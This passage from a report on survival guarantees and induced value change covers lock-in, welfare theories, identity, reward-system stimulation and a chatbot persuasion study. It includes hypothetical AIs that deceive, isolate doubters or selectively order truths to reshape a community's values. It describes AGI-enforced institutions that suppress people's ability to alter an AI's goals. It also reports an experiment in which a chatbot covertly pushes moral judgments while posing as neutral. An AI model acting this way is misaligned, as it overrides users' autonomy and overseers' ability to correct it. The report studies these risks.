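# Human survival with reshaped values: what a guarantee of survival protects, and how induced value change could be recognised

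## Background: a guarantee that keeps humans alive and says nothing about their values

A survival guarantee is a lasting, enforced commitment that nobody will kill humanity off or replace it. It protects humans' existence but doesn't specify what they value. The enforcer is the institution or AI system that interprets the guarantee and acts when somebody breaches it. Writers on the long-term future discuss such guarantees because advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and could also police a promise to protect it. The same technology might reshape human minds by stimulating brains directly, or by deceiving or persuading people. A guarantee could then hold for a million years over people whose values their ancestors would not recognise. Hollow survival is the outcome in which the guarantee is kept but outside influence has replaced or emptied the survivors' values.

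Fear of replacement has spread beyond philosophers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, warned in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and decision-makers, and of a fringe that would replace humanity itself. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest essay in AI Frontiers, names some of that fringe. It quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", and repeats an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. The essay also attacks a compromise that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described, in which digital minds capable of enormous well-being receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the remaining 0.01%. If those resources span the whole cosmos,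 0.01% could still feed a very large human population. Guaranteeing bare survival would therefore take only a tiny share of resources, so even parties who agree on little else are likely to agree to it.

### How a promise could last for millions of years

Human promises weaken over time because states invade each other and rulers die, leaving successors who think differently. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to remove most of these causes. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

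The argument starts with storage. Writing preserves a founder's words but not the founder's judgment about cases nobody foresaw, and no one can now ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never met. An AGI mind, or a computer emulation of a human brain, could hold that judgment in full and answer questions about new cases. Copying then protects the stored data from corruption. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption over some period. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong reading is about 3 in 10,000, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, provided that the errors are independent. One meteor could destroy every copy in a building, so the copies have to be kept in different places.

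A perfectly stored goal is of little use if the AI systems that serve it drift away from it as they learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could guard against drift by starting a freshly reset copy of an AI whenever a hard case arises, telling it only what it needs to know, and letting it judge by the original values. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them argue. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. They are less sure of this step than of the others. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

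The last step is to defend the institution. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it, it could build loyal AI systems in numbers no opponent could match, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from arising. The remaining threats would be alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical events on the scale of the universe. The authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since even a completely stagnant society could stay stable for that long.

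These claims are about what is feasible, and few of them concern what anybody will choose to do. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments fairly likely to arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today, although MacAskill writes in a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, of being "not very confident". The same list includes people's ability to modify themselves in significant and lasting ways, so the means to enforce a guarantee may arrive at around the same time as the means to change the people living under it.

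Lock-in is the usual word for this kind of permanence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and there is much less afterwards. Human extinction would lock in one outcome, and a working survival guarantee would lock in the opposite. They define global value lock-in more narrowly, as the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much reduced range and are very unlikely ever to leave it. Under this definition, if the survivors have no power, an AI could change their values completely without causing value lock-in.

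People might want permanence for several reasons. There are outcomes so bad that people want to prevent them from happening even once, and some protections, such as basic human rights, seem worth making permanent. Permanence could also solve a bargaining problem between parties who distrust each other. They could jointly design an AI that embodies their compromise, give it the power to enforce the terms, and stop worrying about who will cheat later.

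The obvious danger is that a mistake becomes permanent too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers what guarantees the United States could give about the conduct of its AI, explains that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a guarantee lasts only if each system refuses to help build a successor that lacks it. That means deliberately suppressing people's ability to modify an AI's goals, an ability many researchers regard as a basic protection against accidents. The same method could also fix a malicious principle in place. The Future of Life Institute's declaration contains reasons both for and against a permanent guarantee, since it opposes the replacement of humans and also opposes any development that irreversibly limits humanity's options.

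Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman lean towards a middle course, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is sensible, but it is also the design under which reshaped values do the most damage, because if a vote can amend the guarantee, anyone who can reshape the voters' values can amend it too.

### A sample clause and four communities

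A bare survival guarantee might run like this:

> No person, institution or AI system may kill a human being. The enforcer shall keep the human population at one hundred million or more. Every adult is free to have children. The enforcer shall provide every human being with enough food and with medical care. This clause has no end date.

The clause is fictional, but its wording is attractive because an inspector can check every term by counting people, investigating deaths and visiting clinics, without having to find out what anyone thinks.

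Suppose four communities live under the guarantee, each well above the minimum population. Their common ancestors prized self-government and discovery, but hardly anyone in these communities does now.

In the stimulated community, implants activate the reward systems in people's brains, so they feel content all day. Machines feed them and look after their health, and enough of them have children to keep the population steady. They have no particular goals and do not miss having any.

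The members of the manipulated community believe that ambition is a vice, that stillness is the highest good, and that public decisions are best left to machines. They believe this because an AI deceived and pressured them. It made up stories of wars caused by self-government, and it cut doubters off from their friends until they gave in.

The persuaded community holds the same creed. Here the AI made only true statements and no threats, but it chose which true statements people heard and in what order. They studied failed parliaments long before successful ones, and met exhausted explorers before happy ones.

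The self-directed community holds the same creed, word for word. Its members reached it over several generations of reading, arguing and trying different ways of life, without any AI steering them.

All four populations are alive, healthy and content, and all four satisfy the clause. Implants would show up on a scan, and an invented war might leave traces in the records. The persuaded and self-directed communities are much harder to tell apart, because their members believe the same things and nobody lied to either community.

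### What counts as a value, and what counts as changing one

In this report, values are the lasting principles by which people judge many different situations. Caring about honesty is a value because it bears on how a person judges a business deal, a marriage and a politician, while wanting a coffee is only a passing desire. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, has nearly the same definition, which it takes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

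Wireheading means producing pleasure or contentment by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the achievements or relationships that usually cause it. Someone who presses a switch to feel the pride of finishing a novel they never wrote is wireheading. The stimulated community is a society in which everyone is wireheading.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. A companion chatbot manipulates a lonely user if it falsely tells them that their friends have stopped caring about them. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and they could disagree about whether the persuaded community was manipulated, because its AI deceived nobody but did arrange what people would find convincing.

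Induced value change is change in someone's values that an outside agent causes in a way that undermines the person's own control over that change. Sharma and colleagues give an example that needs no exotic technology. Someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. They believe the forest matters, but while talking to an AI assistant they come under pressure, without noticing it, to accept that economic needs should override environmental protection. They still have the facts about the forest right, but their sense of what is important has shifted.

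A value change is authentic if it is the person's own, by whichever test of ownership one applies. The same person might instead spend a year walking in the forest and talking to families who need the work, and conclude that the jobs should come first. The conclusion is the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from it which kind of change took place.

Sharma and colleagues also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even if the aim is to help them. They allow for some deference, as when children follow their parents. Their position is still a view about how people ought to acquire values, and a community that hands down its values by religious authority might well reject it. An enforcer that used their definition would also be committed to that view.

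### Catastrophes that leave humans alive

The study of existential risk has recognised from the start that humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It sorts the possible disasters into four groups, of which only "bangs" involve sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into a more advanced, posthuman form. In a "shriek", some posthuman form does arise, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

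Hollow survival most resembles what Bostrom calls a whimper, though it need not be slow and the survivors need not be posthuman. But his scheme counts a disaster as terminal if the victims die or suffer irreversible damage, such as severe brain injury, that radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. The members of the stimulated community aspire to nothing beyond what they have. To call their condition terminal, we have to judge it by aspirations they no longer hold and explain why those are the ones that count.

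The same difficulty arises in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In a dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry summarises the three types: nobody wants an undesired dystopia but nobody can escape it, only some people want an enforced dystopia (as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*), and most inhabitants want a desired dystopia. All four communities want the lives they have, so if any of them is a dystopia, it is a desired one, and its inhabitants' testimony will not reveal it. The entry also notes that whether a world counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. A theory that counts only pleasant experience might rank the stimulated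 community above the other three.

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor describe "value extinction", in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), as a future in which some form of humanity may survive, but an AI is in control and has values that all present-day humans would consider worthless. This is less close to hollow survival than it sounds, because the term refers to the AI's values, and the survivors might keep their own intact. Conversely, an AI with admirable values could reshape those of the persuaded community, sincerely believing that it was doing the community a favour. Value extinction and hollow survival can therefore occur together, but neither requires the other.

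Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course as an existential endpoint in its own right, and they note that it could happen despite biological survival and material prosperity. Their definition of disempowerment depends on who controls that course and whether humans could ever regain control, so it also leaves out what humans value. People can lose all influence and still keep their own values, and they can keep every vote and every office while something else determines what they will want to vote for.

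The closest phrase is "the death of our humanity", from the introduction to *First Principles & First Values* (2024) by David J. Temple, a pseudonym of Marc Gafni and Zak Stein. Temple uses it for an outcome in which technologies of social control trap people in subhuman forms of life, in contrast to the death of humanity, in which everyone dies. Sharma and colleagues adopt the phrase for the extreme case in which people's judgments and actions are so far from being their own that the people become "substrates" through which AI lives.

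The two works use the same phrase for different reasons. Temple believes that value is built into the universe, so a population can be wrong about it. For Sharma and colleagues, values are personal, and the harm is losing touch with one's own. Even the self-directed community might have lost its humanity on Temple's view, if its creed is mistaken, but on Sharma and colleagues' view it has not, because the creed is its own.

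Under either reading, some lives that the sample clause protects would be unacceptable, which raises two questions. What, if anything, does the clause still achieve for the people who live under it, beyond keeping them alive? And how could an enforcer tell the four communities apart, given that all of them pass inspection, without ruling that the ancestors' values, or its own, were the right ones?

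## What bodily survival secures when values have been replaced

There is a good case for a guarantee that protects people's bodies but not their values. Nearly every moral outlook condemns killing people against their will, including that of most philosophers who think it would be better if humanity eventually died out. The members of the four communities don't want to die. Whatever has happened to their values, the sample clause stops anyone from murdering them, starving them or clearing them away to make room for machines.

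An inspector can check a guarantee of bodily survival without asking what anyone believes, so it gives the enforcer no pretext for punishing people who hold the wrong beliefs. For the same reason, a Benedictine monk and a nightclub owner could both accept it, though they would struggle to agree on what makes a life worth living. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing to one particular vision today would be a great mistake. Adding a list of protected values to the guarantee would be such a commitment.

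Survival also matters because people who are alive could still change their values. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and everything humanity might yet do would still be possible. A reshaped population is in some ways like that 1%, but the survivors of a war want to rebuild, while the members of the stimulated community don't want to change. How much the guarantee of survival achieves for such people depends on how good their lives are now and how likely those lives are to change.

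### How well are the survivors doing?

Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it, as distinct from how admirable it is or how much good it does for others. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases this view on the "experience requirement", the idea that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects your experience. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On the standard version they must actually get it, so someone who wants loyal friends and wrongly believes they have them is missing something. Objective-list theorists think certain things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Their lists differ but typically include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy.

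Here is how each theory would compare the four communities with their ancestors:

| Community | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated | No loss, probably a gain | Few frustrated desires, but few satisfied ones either | Large loss: no achievement, little knowledge |
| Manipulated | No loss once the pressure ends | Loss if they want to know their true history | Loss of knowledge, autonomy and achievement |
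| Persuaded | No loss | No loss by their present desires | Less achievement; autonomy in dispute |
| Self-directed | No loss | No loss by their present desires | Less achievement; autonomy intact |

If the implants work, a hedonist might think the stimulated community better off than any population in history. The AI's threats hurt the manipulated community at the time, but that pain ended when the people who felt it died. Some older traditions would reach a similar verdict for a different reason. Sotala and Gloor describe a view, with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness is the absence of suffering and craving, which implies that people who crave nothing could not be better off.

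The difficulty for a desire theorist is deciding which desires to count. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophical essay, imagines an operation that makes a patient want everything that actually happens. All the patient's desires are then satisfied, so a simple desire theory implies that the operation benefited the patient, even though the patient has lost any motive to act and slides into lethargy. Something close to this has happened to the manipulated and persuaded communities, which leave public decisions to machines and now want to do so.

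If we judge the change by the desires people had before it, nearly every change of desire counts as a loss, including growing up. The ancestors wanted to govern themselves, so this change would be a loss too. *The Desire Machine* points out that by this standard we were all wrong to give up what we wanted as children, and a contented carpenter who once longed to be an astronaut has made a serious mistake. The change in the self-directed community would be as much a loss as the change in the manipulated one. The standard also can't be applied to later generations, who grew up with the creed and have no earlier desires to compare.

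The essay also rejects a milder rule that would approve of changes that make a person's desires more coherent. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires, and a person with no desires at all has a perfectly coherent set, which is close to the condition of the stimulated community. The essay instead gives a satisfied desire more weight the more its object is worth wanting. This would give less weight to a desire for permanent stillness, but someone would have to decide what is worth wanting, and an enforcer that did so would be judging values after all.

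Objective-list theories give the harshest results, including for the self-directed community. If achievement is on the list, a people who gave up ambition after generations of honest argument have still lost something. Only autonomy could separate the persuaded community from the self-directed one, and only if choosing which truths people hear, and in what order, damages their autonomy. A theory of welfare can't settle that case without an account of what makes a change of values a person's own.

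### Would anyone choose the stimulated life?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that contentment is not enough. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance. If experience were all that mattered, you would have no reason to refuse. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they also care about other things, such as actually doing what they seem to be doing and being a certain sort of person.

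This doesn't strictly prove hedonism false, because people might care about things that do them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people prefer reality to a more pleasant illusion, and the best explanation is supposed to be that being in touch with reality is good for them. A critic has to explain this preference some other way.

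De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suggested that status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, may explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in the machine, and whether they would unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose reality. Only 13% did so when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, so the 13% is three people. The Monaco result is still striking, because half the group turned down a life that was both real and full of pleasure.

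De Brigard's stories have the opposite bias, since staying put in them means staying in the machine. Dan Weijers tried to remove both biases. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, giving each one scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality, though about a third of those 66 ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The fairer scenario concerned a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. Of the 77 students who considered what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% chose the machine.

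Only part of that shift concerns the status quo. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points to removing distractions in Nozick's story, 12 to choosing on a stranger's behalf and 12 to giving Boris a past in both worlds. Weijers also tested whether people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave their families. In a newer survey of 140 American adults, 42% thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine. In a second group of 101, who imagined that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% did. In the stimulated community, everyone's relatives have implants too, so concern for people outside would give its members little reason to refuse.

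Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found a different fault. Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable than his real one, and someone who values reality can still think a large amount of pleasure outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 respondents (90%) chose reality for Boris. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study is badly flawed because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The flaw is much less serious than that, because Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two answers.

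None of these machines quite matches the implants, which provide contentment without any imaginary novels or friends. Two other experiments come closer. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) offered all of humanity pure pleasure with no simulated life, and only about one in twenty respondents thought this would be a good future. Perhaps people accept the pill because they would still have a life to feel good about. The stimulated community, which has no goals and is fed by machines, is closer to Inglis's future.

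After these experiments, Nozick's story no longer refutes hedonism by itself. Weijers concludes that the fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters. Still, most of Rowland's respondents preferred a real life to an equally pleasant unreal one, and most of Inglis's rejected bare pleasure. That counts against the stimulated community's way of life and, less directly, the manipulated community's. Members of the manipulated community resemble the businessman in the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example, who is happy because he doesn't know that his family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. The surveys have little bearing on the persuaded community, whose members live in the real world and have heard only true statements from the AI. All the respondents also still had their own values when they answered, and members of the stimulated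 community would presumably give the opposite answers.

### When contentment is weak evidence

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit the available options without the person intending it. He contrasted them with character planning, in which someone sets out to want less, as a Stoic might.

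The economist Amartya Sen saw that adaptation can badly mislead anyone who measures welfare by asking people how they are. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to look at their situation differently. They then began demanding clean water and electricity.

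A report of contentment is evidence of a good life only to the extent that people with good lives are more likely to give it than people with bad ones. Suppose that 90% of people whose lives are going well say they are content, and that 30% of people whose lives are going badly say so. If you are 50% confident that a stranger's life is going well, hearing that they are content should raise your confidence to 75%. If an implant made everyone content however their lives were going, both figures would be 100% and your confidence should stay at 50%.

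It doesn't fall below 50%, though, because adaptation makes contentment uninformative without showing that contented people are badly off. A hedonist will reject even the claim that contentment is uninformative, because hedonists think a good life consists of contentment.

Many people also find it insulting to be told that their satisfaction doesn't count. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, objects when others dismiss disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are. Calling their contentment adaptive assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. Judgments about illness call for similar caution. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death, but they note that such ratings are predictions, not reports of experience.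 The ancestors' horror at the four communities would be the same sort of prediction.

Part of this objection can be answered, because an enforcer can decline to treat contentment as proof that all is well and still leave people to live as they choose. The discount should also vary between communities. It should be heavy for the stimulated community, where implants determine the answer, and for the manipulated community, where doubters lost their friends until they gave in. It should be light for the self-directed community, which tried other ways of life before settling on this one. To apply the discount fairly, someone has to know how people came to want so little, and a contentment survey doesn't record that. Outside influence can also remedy low expectations, as it did in Nussbaum's case.

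### Are the survivors still the people the guarantee was for?

Nozick called plugging into the experience machine a kind of suicide. If changing someone's values literally killed them and put another person in their place, the sample clause would already forbid it.

Parfit's account of identity makes the literal reading hard to defend. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes psychological connectedness as direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many links from one day to the next as in the life of nearly any actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an eighty-year-old who remembers nothing about being five is still continuous with that child.

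If the persuaded community took twenty years to convert, its members would wake each morning with almost all of the previous day's memories, attachments and opinions, so continuity would hold throughout and they would remain the same people. An implant might remove someone's goals in an afternoon, but it would leave their memories, skills and language intact, and might well leave more than half the psychological links in place. But Parfit also thought that direct connectedness matters in its own right and comes in degrees. People can therefore survive a change of values and still lose some of what made survival worth caring about.

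He gave the example of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to inherit large estates. The nobleman signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to when he is older. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The ancestors of the four communities could write a similar instruction into a guarantee. The survivors would then be like the middle-aged nobleman, who is alive and wants his land back but learns that his wishes don't count.

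Ordinary people's judgments give the young nobleman's view some support. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans one of five versions of a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Respondents rated whether the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers meant stronger disagreement. The average was 2.3 when Jim lost nothing and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he lost his memories of his own life and when he lost his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience. In a second study, 209 Americans estimated how much a pill that removed a single trait would change a person. Their average estimates were 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits, 40% for desires, 39% for memories and 38% for perception.

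The stimulated community's loss is closest to Jim's loss of desires, after which his average rating was slightly on the "still Jim" side of neutral. So people with electrodes in their brains could seem more like their old selves than members of the manipulated community, who tell the same jokes as before but now despise what they used to honour. The comparison is rough because Jim lost his conscience altogether, whereas the manipulated community exchanged one set of principles for another. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) describe evidence closer to the manipulated community's case. People judge that a change in widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, would alter someone more than a change in controversial ones, such as those about abortion. If everybody once prized self-government, ceasing to value it should count as a deep change.

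Strohminger and Nichols studied people's beliefs about identity rather than identity itself. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) object that this kind of research, even as a study of belief, confuses being the same person with being similar. For example, people say that a friend is a different person since the divorce without believing that the friend has died.

The puzzle concerns only the people who lived through the change. Their great-grandchildren grew up with the creed, so it did not turn them into different people. If the guarantee was a promise to humanity, and not just to those alive when it began, it covers these descendants as fully as it covered their great-grandparents. Any complaint they have would be about the lives they might have had.

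### What a chance of recovery is worth

MacAskill estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. One is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys nearly all value. The other is how good the future would be if we avoided it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. With illustrative values of 80% and 10%, the product is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

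By the same arithmetic, a survival guarantee could lower the expected value of the future. Suppose a guarantee made survival certain, but the technology behind it also let someone reshape people's values, and the second number fell from 10% to 7%. The expected value would drop from 8% to 7%. MacAskill's definition of survival is also stricter than the sample clause's, because he counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive.

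For a population already living under the guarantee, its value has two parts:

**value of the guarantee = W + p × R**

The guarantee is worth W + pR, where W is the survivors' present welfare, p is the chance that they recover, R is the extra value that recovery would bring, and zero means everyone is dead. Suppose the ancestors put W at 5 and R at 100. If p is 50%, the guarantee is worth 55, of which 50 comes from the prospect of recovery. If p is 1%, it is worth 6. A hedonist might put W at 100 for the stimulated community and care little about p. W could also be negative. Sotala and Gloor consider futures in which more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones, counting everyone who will ever live. The sample clause would make such a future worse, because it obliges the enforcer to keep the population above one hundred million forever, however bad the lives are.

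At first sight, permanence helps, because the chance of recovery accumulates. For a generation to recover, enough people must want to and their attempt must succeed. If each of these has a 10% chance, the chance of recovery is 1% per generation. With a constant chance h per generation, the chance of at least one recovery in n generations is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 1%, that is 63% after 100 generations and nearly 100% after a million years, which is about 40,000 generations. Even a one-in-a-million chance per generation adds up to about 4% over a million years.

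Reshaping undermines the assumption that the chance of recovery stays constant. With each generation, fewer people remember the old values or ever knew somebody who did, and parents bring up their children in the new ones. Suppose the chance halves each generation, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. These chances add up to 2%, so p can never exceed 2%, however long the guarantee lasts. Once nobody wants to recover the old values and nobody new comes to want it, the chance is zero, however complete the libraries are and however ready the enforcer is to help.

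| Chance of recovery in each generation | p after 100 generations | p after 40,000 generations | Value of the guarantee over 40,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | almost 100% | 105 |
| One in a million, constant | 0.01% | 4% | 9 |
| 1%, then halving each time | 2% | 2% | 7 |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 5 |

Value change may be easier to reverse when it depends on brain-stimulating implants than when it comes from a creed. Babies are born without implants, so a single generation that missed the operation would grow up with wants of its own. A creed is harder to interrupt because parents pass it on along with their language.

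The persuaded and self-directed communities, which are hard to distinguish using the theories of welfare, may also differ in p. The self-directed community reasoned its way into its creed, and if it still reads, argues and tries out other ways of life, it could reason its way out. If an AI still decides which truths the persuaded community meets first, that community's chance of changing course depends largely on the AI. MacAskill calls a society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, a "viatopia", and suggests that it would keep many futures open and make its major decisions reflectively. The self-directed community might qualify, even though it values stillness.

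But the figure of 100 for R is the ancestors' estimate. Members of both the persuaded and the self-directed community would say that bringing back ambition and parliaments would be a disaster, that R is therefore negative, and that a low p is one of the best things about their situation.

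## How far values can be moved: brain stimulation and AI conversation

The four communities are fictional, and whether anyone could create them is partly an empirical question. Neuroscientists have been stimulating the brain's reward system since the 1950s, and in the last few years psychologists have measured how far a conversation with an AI can shift what people think. Some of the effects are large, but no experiment has come close to giving a population new values, and several measured something other than values.

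### Wanting without liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief electric current. With the electrode in the septal area, a region deep in the front half of the brain, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. They soon stopped pressing when the current was turned off. In later experiments some hungry rats chose the current over food.

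Something similar has happened to a few people, including a woman whose case Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that the stimulation could also produce erotic sensations. At her worst she used the device all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

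Olds first explained the rats' behaviour by the pleasure the current gave them. Later studies pointed to motivation instead, according to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, a review of the brain's own opioids. Neuroscientists now distinguish wanting a reward, which is being motivated to get it, from liking it, which is the pleasure of having it. *Can they Feel?*, a paper on patients who are aware but unable to communicate, explains that the two usually work together. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed until the late 1980s that wanting and liking necessarily went together, and that their own experiments on rats changed their minds.

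To measure pleasure without relying on effort in those experiments, researchers put sugar water directly into a rat's mouth and watch its face. A rat that likes the taste sticks its tongue out rhythmically. Rats keep doing this after researchers destroy dopamine neurons in the midbrain, so dopamine, which drives the pursuit of rewards, can't be what makes sugar pleasant. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson, who attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that use dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on it.

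Evidence from humans also supports a separate liking system. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), volunteers given naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, got less pleasure from erotic pictures. Activity in several brain reward regions also fell when the reward arrived, but not while they were anticipating it.

A rat that presses a lever all day shows that stimulation can take over an animal's behaviour, but not that the animal is happy. This matters for the stimulated community, whose members feel content and have no particular goals, whereas Olds and Milner's rats pursued a goal frantically. If the community's implants acted mainly on wanting, the members would use them compulsively, and a hedonist would have no reason to think the members better off than their ancestors. To produce contentment, the implants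 would have to act on the smaller systems for liking and keep working for a lifetime. This research neither shows that anyone could build such an implant nor rules it out.

The woman with the thalamic electrode is also poor evidence that stimulation replaces values. She begged her relatives to take the device away, so presumably she still cared about the life she was neglecting, and the stimulation overrode her values without changing them. Stimulation can sometimes add a desire. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* reports binge eating in people treated for Parkinson's disease. Another Parkinson's patient had to choose between two stimulated states in which his mood and conduct were very different. But a new appetite for food is a much smaller change than a new view of what matters. If wireheading did erase a population's values, it would probably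 do so indirectly, because people who spent their lives on stimulation would stop acting on their values and would not teach them to their children.

### Five minutes with a moral chatbot

Conversation acts on people's judgments more directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong each read about eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a judge hearing a friend's case. After reading each case, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again.

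In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to move the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. They also told it to use questions and comparisons, raising foreseeable harm to make the rating stricter and situational pressure to make it more lenient. In the other four rounds, the chatbot made small talk, such as asking whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

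About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again. All 47 had at least one conversation in which the chatbot pushed for leniency, and 26 of them also had one in which it pushed for strictness. Their average ratings of immorality were as follows:

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
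| More lenient rating | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (small talk) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

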